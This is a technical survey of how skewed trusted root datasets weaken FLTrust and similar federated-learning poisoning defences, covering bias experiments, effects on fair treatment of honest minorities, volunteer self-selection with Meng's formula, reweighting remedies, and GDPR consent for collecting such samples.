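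The table gives FLTrust's error rate under the adaptive attack when a fifth of the clients are malicious. The last column gives its error rate without an attack, at a bias probability of 0.8.

| Data | Balanced | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even split | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, uneven split | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
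| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Phone sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

Skew in the sample does little damage up to 0.4, except perhaps on CIFAR-10. At higher values the method fails abruptly, between 0.4 and 0.6 on three of the datasets and between 0.6 and 0.8 on the other three. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rate jumps from 0.16 to 0.90, the level of random guessing, from one tested value to the next. Cao and colleagues tested no values inside those ranges, so the thresholds could lie anywhere within them.

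Some other attacks succeed at a lower bias than the adaptive attack does. On evenly split MNIST at a bias of 0.6, the error rate was 0.89 under the Krum attack but only 0.12 under the adaptive attack. An operator can't choose its attacker, so the worst result matters, and FLTrust withstood every attack at 0.6 only on unevenly split MNIST and the phone sensors. Oddly, it failed first on the even split, which should be the easier case. Chance may partly affect where the method breaks.

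Accuracy without an attack gives little warning that the sample is too skewed to protect the model. With a bias of 0.8, an operator training on Fashion-MNIST would see an error rate of 0.16 and might conclude that the sample was good enough, but the first serious attack would ruin the model. A bias of 0.8 spoiled training without an attack only on CIFAR-10.

### Why the failure is abrupt

A simplified calculation gives a possible explanation. Suppose there are 80 honest clients and 20 malicious ones. The honest updates share a common direction, but noise turns each one 60 degrees away from it, giving a cosine of 0.5. Let θ be the angle between the reference update and the common direction, and let every rescaled update have length 1.

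An honest client then has a score of 0.5 × cos θ, and its update moves the model 0.5 units in the right direction. Together the honest clients contribute 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × cos θ, or 20 × cos θ. A malicious client wants to push the model backwards while keeping a positive score. Its best choice is an update 90 − θ/2 degrees from the reference, on the side away from the honest clients. Twenty such clients contribute −10 × (1 − cos θ). Before the server divides by the total score, the model's progress is therefore

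30 × cos θ − 10

This is positive as long as θ is below about 71 degrees, and the model keeps learning, though more slowly. Above that limit, the model moves in the wrong direction, and if this continues for many rounds, it ends up performing closer to random guessing than to a slightly worse model. The limit is lower when honest updates are noisier. If their cosine with the common direction is 0.3 instead of 0.5, it falls to about 54 degrees, which may be one reason the threshold varies between datasets.

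Without attackers, skew multiplies every honest client's score by the same factor, cos θ, which cancels when each score is divided by the total. The model therefore learns as well as it would without skew until θ reaches 90 degrees. This fits the fairly low error rates in most of the last column.

### A second test on shopping records

Mouri and colleagues repeated the bias test in 2026 on the Purchase dataset, in which shopping records are divided into 100 classes. They used the stronger version of their XFED attack, again with a fifth of the clients malicious. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

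| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack | Points lost under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 | 65.08% |
| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 | 61.57% |
| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 | 58.25% |
| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 | 47.08% |
| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 | 43.11% |

There is no sudden collapse, even though the skew is more extreme than it looks from the numbers. At 0.9, only ten examples are left for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes are missing from the sample. Even 0.1 isn't balanced, because one class has ten times its fair share. XFED isn't designed to exploit FLTrust in particular, and an attack that was might have caused a sharper drop. However, accuracy without an attack fell by nearly 14 points, which the calculation above doesn't predict.

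Mouri and colleagues call FLTrust "highly sensitive" to the class distribution of its root dataset. In their main comparison, Multi-Krum, which needs no trusted data, kept about 57% accuracy on Purchase. Under the same attack, FLTrust did slightly better than Multi-Krum with a root dataset bias of 0.5 and about 10 points worse with a bias of 0.7. On these data, an operator whose sample had a bias of 0.7 would do better to discard it and use Multi-Krum.

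### Differences other than class proportions

Both tests vary only the class proportions. Cao and colleagues drew even their skewed samples from the clients' pooled data, so the samples had too many of one digit but came from the same writers as the clients' digits. Real volunteers may use another language or an older phone, or type differently. These differences are also harder to spot, because an operator can count the labels in a hundred photographs but can't tell from the labels that one brand of phone took most of them.

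*Robust Federated Learning* (2020) gives some reason to worry about differences between devices. It models each device's images as distorted by a linear transformation plus a constant offset, and finds that these distortions alone can significantly lower a model's accuracy for a new user. But it didn't test a root dataset, and a model can misclassify a phone's images even when updates from that phone still point in roughly the right direction.

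Shestakov and colleagues tested a trusted set whose images looked different from the clients'. The difference slowed training but didn't prevent it from converging. This is encouraging, but they used 1,500 trusted images and Grad-BANT instead of FLTrust, and they split the clients' data evenly, so no honest client stood out from the rest.

In the sketch-recognition experiments of Perifanis and Pavlidis, the root dataset also differed from the clients' data, though this wasn't what they set out to study. The root dataset was a random selection of ordinary sketches left over from central training, while the clients held the sketches that were hardest for the centrally trained model. FLTrust still matched plain averaging when nobody attacked, at about 97.6% accuracy. But the test images came from the same ordinary sketches as the root dataset, so this figure doesn't show whether the model was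 as accurate on the clients' own sketches. The server was also training only the last layer of a network that already worked, which is easier than training a whole model.

The most realistic test, in *FoggyTrust*, used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients per habitat. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 64% to 43%, a far larger loss than on any dataset in the original FLTrust paper. Differences between habitats are one plausible cause. Others are that a sample of 100 examples can't cover the task's 151 categories, and that training stopped after 200 rounds. Plain averaging also beat FLTrust and every other defence tested, even under attack, which suggests that the results reflect the difficulty of the data more than the effect of skew.

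None of these experiments used examples from actual volunteers, or varied the number of people who supplied the sample.

### What skew does to honest minorities

An average error rate can hide the harm that a skewed sample does to a minority of clients. Suppose all clients are honest, but most send updates that lie 30 degrees from the reference update, while a minority, perhaps people who type in another language, send updates that lie 80 degrees from it. The trust scores are cos 30° = 0.87 and cos 80° = 0.17, so each minority client has a fifth of the influence of a majority client. If the minority makes up 10% of the clients, it gets about 2% of the weight. Past 90 degrees, its updates get no weight, and the model learns only the patterns in its data that also appear in the majority's data.

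Rescaling makes this worse. Under plain averaging, a group that the model serves badly tends to send longer updates, because its errors are larger, and these gradually move the model towards the group. FLTrust shortens those updates to the length of the reference update, so their extra length can no longer offset the weight they lose for pointing away from the reference.

A minimum score for taking part wouldn't help. The malicious clients in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments mostly averaged more than 0.17, so a cutoff high enough to exclude them would exclude the honest minority too.

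*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) found this kind of loss in a defence that accepts or rejects whole updates. When the classes were spread very unevenly among clients, the defence accepted a smaller share of the honest clients. Judging each client against the others in the same round, instead of against a fixed standard, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The published acceptance rates don't show whether the rejected honest clients were mainly those with unusual or small datasets. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold to how much the clients differ, or putting doubtful clients on probation instead of excluding them permanently.

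One task in *GuardFed* was to predict from census-style records whether a person has a high income. The paper compared the shares of high-income women and high-income men that each model identified correctly. With no attackers and evenly split data, these shares differed by 27 percentage points under FLTrust and by 2 points under plain averaging. The gap was 30 points under another defence that relies on server data and 3 points under the median, which uses no server data.

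So a root dataset can make a model much less fair. The data here were evenly split, so every client had a similar mix of women and men, and down-weighting of minority clients can't be the cause. Something about the reference update itself must have favoured one group. The effect also depends on the data. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, the gap between racial groups under FLTrust was 10 points with evenly split data, slightly smaller than under plain averaging. With uneven data, it was 20 points under FLTrust and 15 under plain averaging.

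### Quotas and weights

Class skew is the easiest kind to fix. The operator can set a quota for each class and collect until every quota is full, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did with their 100 sketches per class. In the bias test on CIFAR-10, a balanced sample had an error rate of 0.20 under the adaptive attack, against 0.68 for one with a bias of 0.6, which suggests how much quotas could help. Discarding the surplus examples is a poor substitute because it can shrink the sample sharply. If 80 of 100 examples belong to one class, only about 22 remain after balancing.

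Quotas can also cover languages, phones or age groups if volunteers say which group they belong to, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten classes, three languages and two kinds of phone make 60 combinations, so a sample of 100 would have fewer than two examples of each on average. The operator could instead set separate quotas for classes, languages and phones, and accept that some combinations will be missing. For next-word prediction, only quotas by type of user or message are practical, because every word in the vocabulary is a class.

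When the operator can't collect more, it can give the examples different weights. GuardFed's server does this when it trains its reference model. An example from group a with label y gets the weight

w = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

where P(a) and P(y) are the shares of the sample with that group and that label, and P(a, y) is the share with both. Suppose a sample of 100 people includes 30 women, 3 of them with high incomes, and 70 men, 27 of them with high incomes. The weight for a high-income woman is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.03 = 3, and for a high-income man it is 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.27, or about 0.78. After weighting, 30% of each group has a high income, so the reference model can't use gender as a shortcut.

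However, those three women now count as nine, so if one of them is unusual or malicious, her influence triples too. Weighting also can't represent anyone missing from the sample, and neither can GuardFed's synthetic data. GuardFed's server holds 1% of the original training data and generates four times that amount by imitating each feature's distribution and the correlations between features. If the real examples are skewed, the synthetic ones will be too.

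### Several reference updates

Another remedy is to use more than one reference, since a single one has to suit every client. FoggyTrust gives each group of similar clients its own root dataset. The server then averages the groups' updates without scoring them, so a minority with its own group keeps its full share of the final average.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients in ten groups, formed according to the class that dominated each client's data.

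| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Krum attack | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Trim attack | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Scaling attack | 50.4% | 52.1% |

In the wildlife test, FoggyTrust was much more accurate than FLTrust under the Krum and Trim attacks. Under the Trim attack, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 43% for FLTrust. On the two simpler image sets the methods were close, apart from a gain of about 3 points for FoggyTrust on MNIST under the Trim attack.

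The comparison isn't quite fair to FLTrust, which had 100 trusted examples while FoggyTrust had 100 for each of its ten groups. When the experimenters split one sample of 100 into ten parts, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST with no attack dropped from 96% to 79%. FLTrust also performed far worse in these experiments than in the original FLTrust paper, which reported 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Krum attack. The experimenters couldn't reproduce that result and suspect undisclosed differences in the setup, which is also a reason to treat the thresholds in the bias test as rough.

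Small groups are also easier to take over. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server randomly assigns everyone to groups of ten, the chance that at least one group will be half or more malicious is roughly one in four. An attacker who can influence the assignment, for example by claiming to speak a rare language, could fill a whole group. The server doesn't score the groups' updates, so that group's update would enter the average at the second stage.

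DiverseFL takes this remedy to its extreme by using a separate reference for each client, which requires a sample from every client. Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, assigning different levels of trust to parts of the root dataset. An operator could then give vetted employees' examples more influence than volunteers', though that would bring back some of the employees' skew.

### Fairness in the trust score

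GuardFed also changes the score itself. It multiplies the usual clipped cosine, c, by a penalty for unfairness:

trust = c × e^(−τ × F)

Here F is the gap between groups in the client's model, which the server measures on its own data, and τ sets how severe the penalty is. With τ = 5, for example, a gap of 0.05 reduces the score by about a fifth, and a gap of 0.30 by almost four fifths. The server then takes an equal-weight average of all updates whose trust exceeds a cutoff.

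In the income test with no attackers and evenly split data, GuardFed had a gap of 2 points, compared with FLTrust's 27, and slightly higher accuracy (83.7% against 82.4%). With uneven data, and with some attackers disrupting the model's training and others falsifying the gender in their records, GuardFed's gap was 1.5 points and FLTrust's was 22. Putting a separate fairness filter in front of FLTrust still gave a gap of 31 points in the test without attackers, so the weighted reference and the new score seem to matter.

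However, the model failed completely when attackers were present and the penalty was too large (τ = 50). GuardFed also protects groups in the model's predictions, which isn't the same as protecting unusual clients. Its score still begins with the cosine, so an honest client 80 degrees from the reference starts at 0.17, as before. The client counts in full if that is above the cutoff, which is better than under FLTrust, but is ignored if it is below.

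The published tests cover only tables of personal records and attributes with two groups, such as women and men. The method also requires the server to know which group each person in its sample belongs to, so volunteers would have to provide their gender or race along with their data.

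## How volunteers' data differ from other users' data

The experimenters in the bias tests skewed the samples on purpose, whereas real volunteers skew a sample by choosing whether to take part and what to share. Google came closest to measuring the effect of these choices in 2018, when it trained the same next-word model for Gboard twice, once on text that users had agreed to share and once by federated learning on phones.

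### Gboard's opted-in logs

*Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) reports the comparison. The volunteers were English-speaking users in the United States who had opted to share snippets of what they typed in Google's own apps. Gboard logged snippets only sporadically from each person and cut them to a few words. Google then removed identifying information and kept only snippets that began at the start of a sentence. This left about 7.5 billion sentences for training, averaging 4.1 words each.

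The federated model learned from text stored on 1.5 million phones. Gboard hadn't shortened this text, and some of it came from other companies' apps. The table shows recall, the share of words that each model's top suggestion got right. The n-gram model, which Gboard was already using, predicts from counts of short word sequences.

| Tested on | N-gram model | Trained on opted-in logs | Trained on phones |
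|---|---|---|---|
| Opted-in logs | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |

All three models did worse on the phones' text than on the logs, by 0.5 points for the n-gram model, 0.6 for the federated model and 1.5 for the model trained on the logs. The extra drop of about 0.9 points is a rough measure of how much the mismatch between the logs and the phones' text hurt the log-trained model, with a margin of error of about half a point. In live use, the federated and log-trained models were only 0.06 points apart, and users clicked on their suggestions about equally often.

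So a model trained only on opted-in text was almost as useful as one trained on phones. This suggests that training on the logs moved the model in broadly the right direction, as training on a root dataset must. But the logs held billions of sentences, enough to average out their writers' quirks, and a root dataset of a hundred examples is too small to do that.

The logs differed from the text on phones in the mix of apps, as well as in who had agreed to share. Text typed into web pages made up 35% of the logs but 5% of the text on phones. Social media apps supplied 16% of the text on phones, but the logs had no social media category. To match the phones, roughly 30% of the logged text would have had to come from a different kind of app.

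Hard and colleagues consider the phones' text more representative because it was neither truncated nor limited to Google's apps. They didn't test whether people who opt in type differently from people who don't, and they note that the two models were trained with different methods. The 0.9 points therefore combine several effects, and the part due to self-selection is unknown. Google could have measured that part by testing one model on the phones of users who shared snippets and users who didn't, counting only text from the same apps.

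Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard*. Their logs held about 370 million snippets from users who had agreed to share text from selected apps. A filter removed every sentence that software couldn't confidently label as English, which probably excluded many messages that mix languages. On the text on users' phones, the federated model picked the right emoji 25.6% of the time and the log-trained model 23.9%. In live use, the federated model increased the number of emoji people sent by 5.5%, compared with 3.6% for the log-trained model. Only about 3% of the snippets contained an emoji, so a random root dataset of 100 snippets would have about three useful examples.

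The gap may also depend on the language. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019) compared federated models with one trained on centralised logs. In live use, the best federated model raised accuracy from 10.0% to 10.5% in American English, and from 8.6% to 9.7% in Brazilian Portuguese. But they built the federated models by a different method, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gain.

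### Selection among the phones themselves

These studies are now out of date. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes a Google system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to secure enclaves, where published programs do the training. Google can't read the uploads, and users take part unless they opt out.

The paper also shows that the older system, which trained on the phones, had its own selection problem. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

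The phones in the 2018 comparison weren't a random sample of users either. They needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory and had to be charging, idle and on an unmetered network. For scoring, the root dataset should match the clients that take part, because the server compares it with their updates. For a useful model, it should match everyone who will use the model, including owners of cheap phones who may be unable to take part in training. Augenstein, Partridge and colleagues (2021) add in *Jointly Learning from Decentralized (Federated) and Centralized Data to Mitigate Distribution Shift* that even data from users' devices may lack some of the inputs a model will receive in use.

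### Who volunteers elsewhere

Health research has better measurements of self-selection. UK Biobank, a British health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared these volunteers with census records for people of the same ages in the same areas. The volunteers were about 3.5 years older on average, but 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census.

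Relationships between variables were wrong too. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were slightly less likely to. Such errors matter more for a root dataset than wrong averages, because a model learns relationships between inputs and answers. A server that scored updates against such a sample could give honest clients lower scores for having learned the correct relationship.

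Similar gaps would affect a model for hospitals. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* found 10% fewer cancers among the volunteers than in the population, and over 30% fewer cases of lung and cervical cancer. Volunteers for a root dataset may differ less from other users, however, because they would only have to tap "agree" on a phone, while UK Biobank participants had to visit an assessment centre.

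Donated voice recordings are closer to what an app operator might collect. The English part of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) has 2.57 million recordings by 99,724 people reading sentences aloud. Among speakers who gave their gender, men outnumber women by more than three to one. People in their twenties made 39% of the recordings with a stated age, and people of sixty or over made 8%. But 78% of the speakers gave no gender and 77% gave no age, so the true mix could be quite different. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* has since announced version 26.0 and doesn't list English among the fastest-growing languages, so these shares have probably changed little.

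A few people can also dominate a group. Only 267 speakers gave their accent as Scottish, but they made about 255 recordings each, ten times the average for all speakers. About 93% of the sentences come from Wikipedia, so even a perfectly representative set of speakers would mostly be reading encyclopedia text aloud, which differs from how people talk to their phones. An operator that asks volunteers to type set passages would have the same problem.

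Studies of phone data find milder selection. *Person-related selection bias in mobile sensing research* used two large panels and found that younger people, men and people more open to new experiences were more willing to let researchers collect data from their phones. The effects were small to moderate, much like those in online surveys. Android owners also had less education and lower incomes on average than iPhone owners, so an operator that recruits on only one platform skews its sample even before people decide whether to volunteer.

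Many people who agree to share their data never do, so *Opting in but not Donating?*, a study of Google search histories during the 2025 German election, treats willingness and completion as separate steps. Differences between groups can compound across the two steps. If 10% of younger users agree and 80% of those finish, while 5% of older users agree and 40% of those finish, younger users are twice as likely to agree but four times as likely to end up in the sample.

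### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such selection distorts an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where N is the number of people in the population, n is the number in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across all N people between that quantity and taking part (counted as 1 for those who do and 0 for those who don't).

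The formula holds regardless of how people came to take part. The error of the sample average equals the covariance between taking part and the quantity, divided by the share of people who take part, f = n/N. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), so dividing it by f gives the formula.

Suppose 300 of a million clients volunteer, and the correlation between volunteering and the quantity being estimated is 0.005. The square root of (1,000,000 − 300)/300 is about 57.7, so the error in the volunteers' average is 0.005 × 57.7 × σ, or 0.29σ, where σ is the quantity's standard deviation. A random sample of only 12 clients would typically have the same error, since σ/√12 is also 0.29σ. Random sampling also produces some correlation by chance, typically around 1/√N, which is 0.001 for a million clients. The volunteers' correlation is five times as large, so their error is about five times that of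 a random sample of 300, and equals that of a random sample 25 times smaller.

In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 means strong self-selection. Suppose the quantity is a trait that half of all clients have, such as using a particular brand of phone. Then 64% of the volunteers have it, so clients with the trait are 1.8 times as likely to volunteer as clients without it. Even if every volunteer had the trait, the correlation would be only 0.017.

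Using a survey on the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting a preference, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely to report theirs. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, that correlation shifts the result by about 2.5 percentage points and makes 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. In a sample of 300 from a million, the same correlation would shift the result much further. The election estimate shouldn't be assumed to hold for keyboard data, and an operator may find it easier to estimate how much more likely one group is to volunteer than another.

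Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't help. If clients with the trait stay 1.8 times as likely to volunteer, 64% of 3,000 volunteers will still have it, and the larger sample will still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 12. The table applies Meng's formula to van Alten and colleagues' figures for the 491,268 UK Biobank volunteers in their analysis.

| Characteristic | Census | Volunteers | Worth in random draws |
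|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 7 |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 30 |
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 35 |
| University education | 27.8% | 33.6% | 60 |
| Female | 50.8% | 54.6% | 173 |
| Lives alone | 18.1% | 18.5% | several thousand |

Data from half a million volunteers estimated home ownership only as accurately as a random sample of seven people would, but estimated how many people live alone as accurately as a random sample of several thousand. Because the same sample can be good for one purpose and useless for another, an operator needs to know which characteristics affect its own model. For a keyboard model, home ownership probably matters little, while age and language matter a lot.

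For a root dataset, the quantity can be the slope of the model's error for any single parameter. With the illustrative noise level used earlier (v = 1,000), 300 random examples give a reference update with a cosine of 0.48 to the true direction. If volunteering had a correlation of 0.005 with every parameter's slope, the cosine would be 0.11. This case is pessimistic, because self-selection by age or language probably leaves many parameters undistorted.

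Some researchers dispute that the formula is a fair test of a sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of Covid vaccination in India and found that one with about 25,000 answers a week had an average error of 37%, while one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%. But *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to similar criticism of the larger survey's American data, argues that the survey was meant to detect sudden changes and local differences, which a biased sample can still do. FLTrust also requires less of a sample than estimating an average does, since it needs only a rough direction.

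### Employees and paid annotators

Employees and annotators may differ more from the user population than volunteers do. For example, 30% of users might work with computers, compared with 90% of the operator's staff. By Meng's formula, a staff sample of any size would then estimate any quantity that depends directly on this trait less accurately than one random user would.

Employees and paid annotators probably differ from other users in different ways. Employees who use the app in their daily lives produce the right kind of data, but they aren't typical users. An operator can hire annotators of every age and region, but they write for pay rather than to message a friend. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025), who work on Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, say in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* that web pages, textbooks and conversations are a poor match for what people type on phones,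 and that models trained only on such text make poor keyboards. Text from annotators could be a closer match, but someone would have to check.

Employees and annotators are less of a concern when they hardly affect the data. An employee's photograph of a stop sign is about as good as anyone else's. Annotators who only label pictures that users supply also don't affect whose pictures are in the sample.

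### Recruitment quotas and weights

When recruiting, an operator can reduce self-selection by inviting users at random and setting a quota for each group. If 8% of younger users and 2% of older users accept, the operator has to invite 1,875 younger and 7,500 older users to get 150 of each. An open call is cheaper, but the operator doesn't know how many people in each group saw it and turned it down.

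The operator should set quotas by number of people and take the same number of examples from each person. Abouelenin and colleagues found that some SwiftKey users had about 67,000 sentences and others only 20, so a random draw of sentences would come mostly from the heaviest typists. The operator also has to refresh the sample. Privacy rules had limited SwiftKey's earlier training data to text from 2018 or before, and the resulting models handled recent language poorly.

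Attackers can most easily fill the quotas of groups that rarely volunteer, because fewer honest users compete for the places.

After recruiting, the operator can correct for the remaining differences by weighting each volunteer in inverse proportion to the estimated chance that someone like them would take part. In UK Biobank, correcting for health alone would give a volunteer in poor health a weight of 9.3/4.4, or about 2.1, and everyone else about 0.95. Van Alten and colleagues estimated these chances from about ten characteristics, including age, education, region and the number of cars in the household. Their weights removed 87% of the bias in the relationships they tested.

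That figure overstates how well the method works, because the weights used the same variables that the test examined. When van Alten and colleagues left the two variables in each relationship out of the weights, weighting removed about 69% of the bias. This lower figure is the better guide for operators, because they seldom know which characteristics matter most.

Weighting also makes a sample noisier, because a few people count for a lot. It reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size to 32% of the original, and the same reduction would give 300 volunteers an effective size of about 96. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this usual measure ignores any bias left after weighting. If weighting removed 69% of the bias and 68% of the effective size of the 300 volunteers in Meng's example, they would be about as accurate as 54 random draws. That is far better than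 the 12 they would match without weighting, but both percentages come from a health study of middle-aged Britons.

Weights and quotas can correct only for characteristics the operator can measure. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) studied a poll on the 2024 American election whose respondents had been matched to the population. The poll still got Trump's share wrong, and its errors were larger in states with larger samples. People who distrust the operator might cause a similar bias in keyboard data. Few of them will volunteer, whatever their age, and they may write about different things from other users of the same age and language.

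An operator could have reweighted Gboard's logs to reduce web text from 35% to 5%, but reweighting could not have supplied the missing social media posts.

Google has also tried weighting examples by how much they resemble users' text. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) weighted sentences written by a large language model. They scored each sentence with two small models, one trained on public web text and the other trained further on users' phones by federated learning. A sentence gets a weight of up to 2 if the second model assigns it a high enough probability relative to the first, and as little as 0.01 if not.

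The researchers chose the weighting formula so that weighted test results would predict how ten models had performed with real users. In cross-validation, the average prediction error fell by about a quarter, but it varied so much between tests that the improvement could be due to chance. The same method could flag volunteers' examples that look unlike ordinary typing, though it has the usual drawback of outlier filters.

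### Checking the match without seeing client data

An operator can compare its sample with other users' data through totals alone. Chen and colleagues had phones count words from a fixed list and combined the counts from about 500 phones at a time. To stop heavy typists from dominating, they multiplied each phone's counts by

λ / max(λ, total words counted on that phone)

If each phone's contribution is capped at λ = 1,000 words, a phone with 5,000 words counts as 1,000 and a phone with 200 counts in full. Comparing the totals across phones with the volunteers' word counts would show which topics and dialects the sample lacks. When Chen and colleagues replaced word frequencies from centralised logs with frequencies from phones, accuracy in live use didn't measurably change, but the share of typed words missing from the model's vocabulary fell slightly. Even if volunteers use the same words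 as other users at the same rates, their sentences may still differ.

The server can also compare volunteers with other users by testing a model on their phones. It sends out the current model, and each phone returns only the model's accuracy on local text. Averaging the results separately for volunteers and everyone else would provide the comparison missing from the 2018 study. A difference would show that volunteers' data are unusual even before the operator chooses which apps to log or how to shorten the text. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the two groups' data are alike, because a model can be equally accurate on both and still make different mistakes.

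With Google's newer system, a program in the enclave could compare the volunteers' examples directly with millions of uploads and release only a summary. Each upload is tied to a published list of permitted programs, so this program would have to be on the list before phones upload their data.

The most relevant check for FLTrust is the cosine between the reference update and the average of many clients' updates, which the server can compute even under secure aggregation. This check can reveal a skew that all the volunteers share. The pilot test for choosing a sample size can't, because it only compares one half of the volunteers with the other. If the pilot test predicts a cosine of 0.48 from noise alone and the measured cosine averages 0.34 over many rounds, the ratio is 0.71, which corresponds to a skew of about 45 degrees.

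That estimate assumes that most clients are honest, since the average includes attackers' updates. Any random noise the operator adds for privacy also lowers the cosine, which would make the sample look more skewed than it is. An average can also hide a minority whose updates point in a different direction. To find such a group, the server would have to repeat the check on separate averages for each language or type of phone, with enough clients in each to keep individual updates hidden.

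## What consent, data protection and payment cost

To weight a sample by age or language, an operator has to ask volunteers for personal details as well as examples, and European law sets conditions for collecting both. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a typed message stored under a user's account number and a photograph of a stop sign that the operator can trace to its sender.

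An operator needs one of six legal grounds to handle such data. Consent is the obvious one for volunteers. The main alternative is the operator's "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the operator's reasons against the rights of the people concerned.

### What makes consent valid

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains these conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

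Consent is freely given only if people can refuse or withdraw it without losing anything. One of the EDPB's examples is a photo-editing app that won't work unless users let it track their location for advertising. Their consent is invalid because photo editing doesn't require location tracking. A keyboard's operator therefore can't require users to share ten messages before autocorrect works, or make the keyboard worse for volunteers who leave. In another EDPB example, an app loses some of its functions after a user stops sharing movement data. This means the original consent was never valid, and the operator must delete all the data it collected that way.

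Informed consent requires the operator to explain in plain language who is collecting the data, what data will be collected, how it will be used and how to withdraw. For a root dataset, the operator should also explain that annotators will read the examples. Consent is unambiguous if the volunteer does something to give it, such as tapping "yes", so a box that the operator has already ticked doesn't count. The operator also has to be able to prove that each person agreed, for instance by keeping a copy of the screen they saw.

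Even valid consent doesn't permit an operator to collect data it doesn't need. If examples written by staff or generated by a computer score updates just as well, the operator has little reason to collect private messages, which could weaken the case for opt-in samples. Mai and colleagues' success with computer-font letters suggests that such substitutes might work, although their method also trained on the letters. A pilot comparing the substitutes with users' messages would therefore be useful both as legal evidence and for engineering.

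### Scoring updates as a purpose

Consent has to be for a specific purpose. The EDPB warns that "IT-security purposes" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague without more detail. An operator would probably need something closer to "We will use the ten messages you choose to check whether other phones are sending harmful changes to our next-word model."

An operator with consent for such a narrow purpose would have to ask users again before training the model on their messages, as Hybrid-FL does with uploads, or using them to train a different model. In the guidelines' example, a television company that collected viewing habits to suggest films has to ask again before using them to target advertising. The same limit applies to text that users have already shared for another reason. Google's opted-in keyboard logs would be a convenient source of a root dataset, but Google could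 use them this way only if the users had agreed or Google had another legal ground for doing so.

Each purpose needs separate consent. An operator might ask for permission to use a volunteer's examples to score updates, to use them to measure the model's accuracy, and to keep the volunteer's age and language for weighting. Each extra question gives people another chance to refuse, so the examples available for measuring accuracy may come from a smaller and less typical group than those available for scoring.

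### Legitimate interests as an alternative

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers AI models, says that no legal ground ranks above another. An operator relying on legitimate interests must pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest.

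A root dataset should pass the first test easily, since the opinion lists better threat detection in an information system as an example of a legitimate interest. The second test is harder to pass, for the reason already given about invented examples. The third depends partly on what users reasonably expect. People who have read that their text stays on their phones don't expect the operator to upload any of it, so an operator that promised this would have a weak case for taking even a hundred messages without asking.

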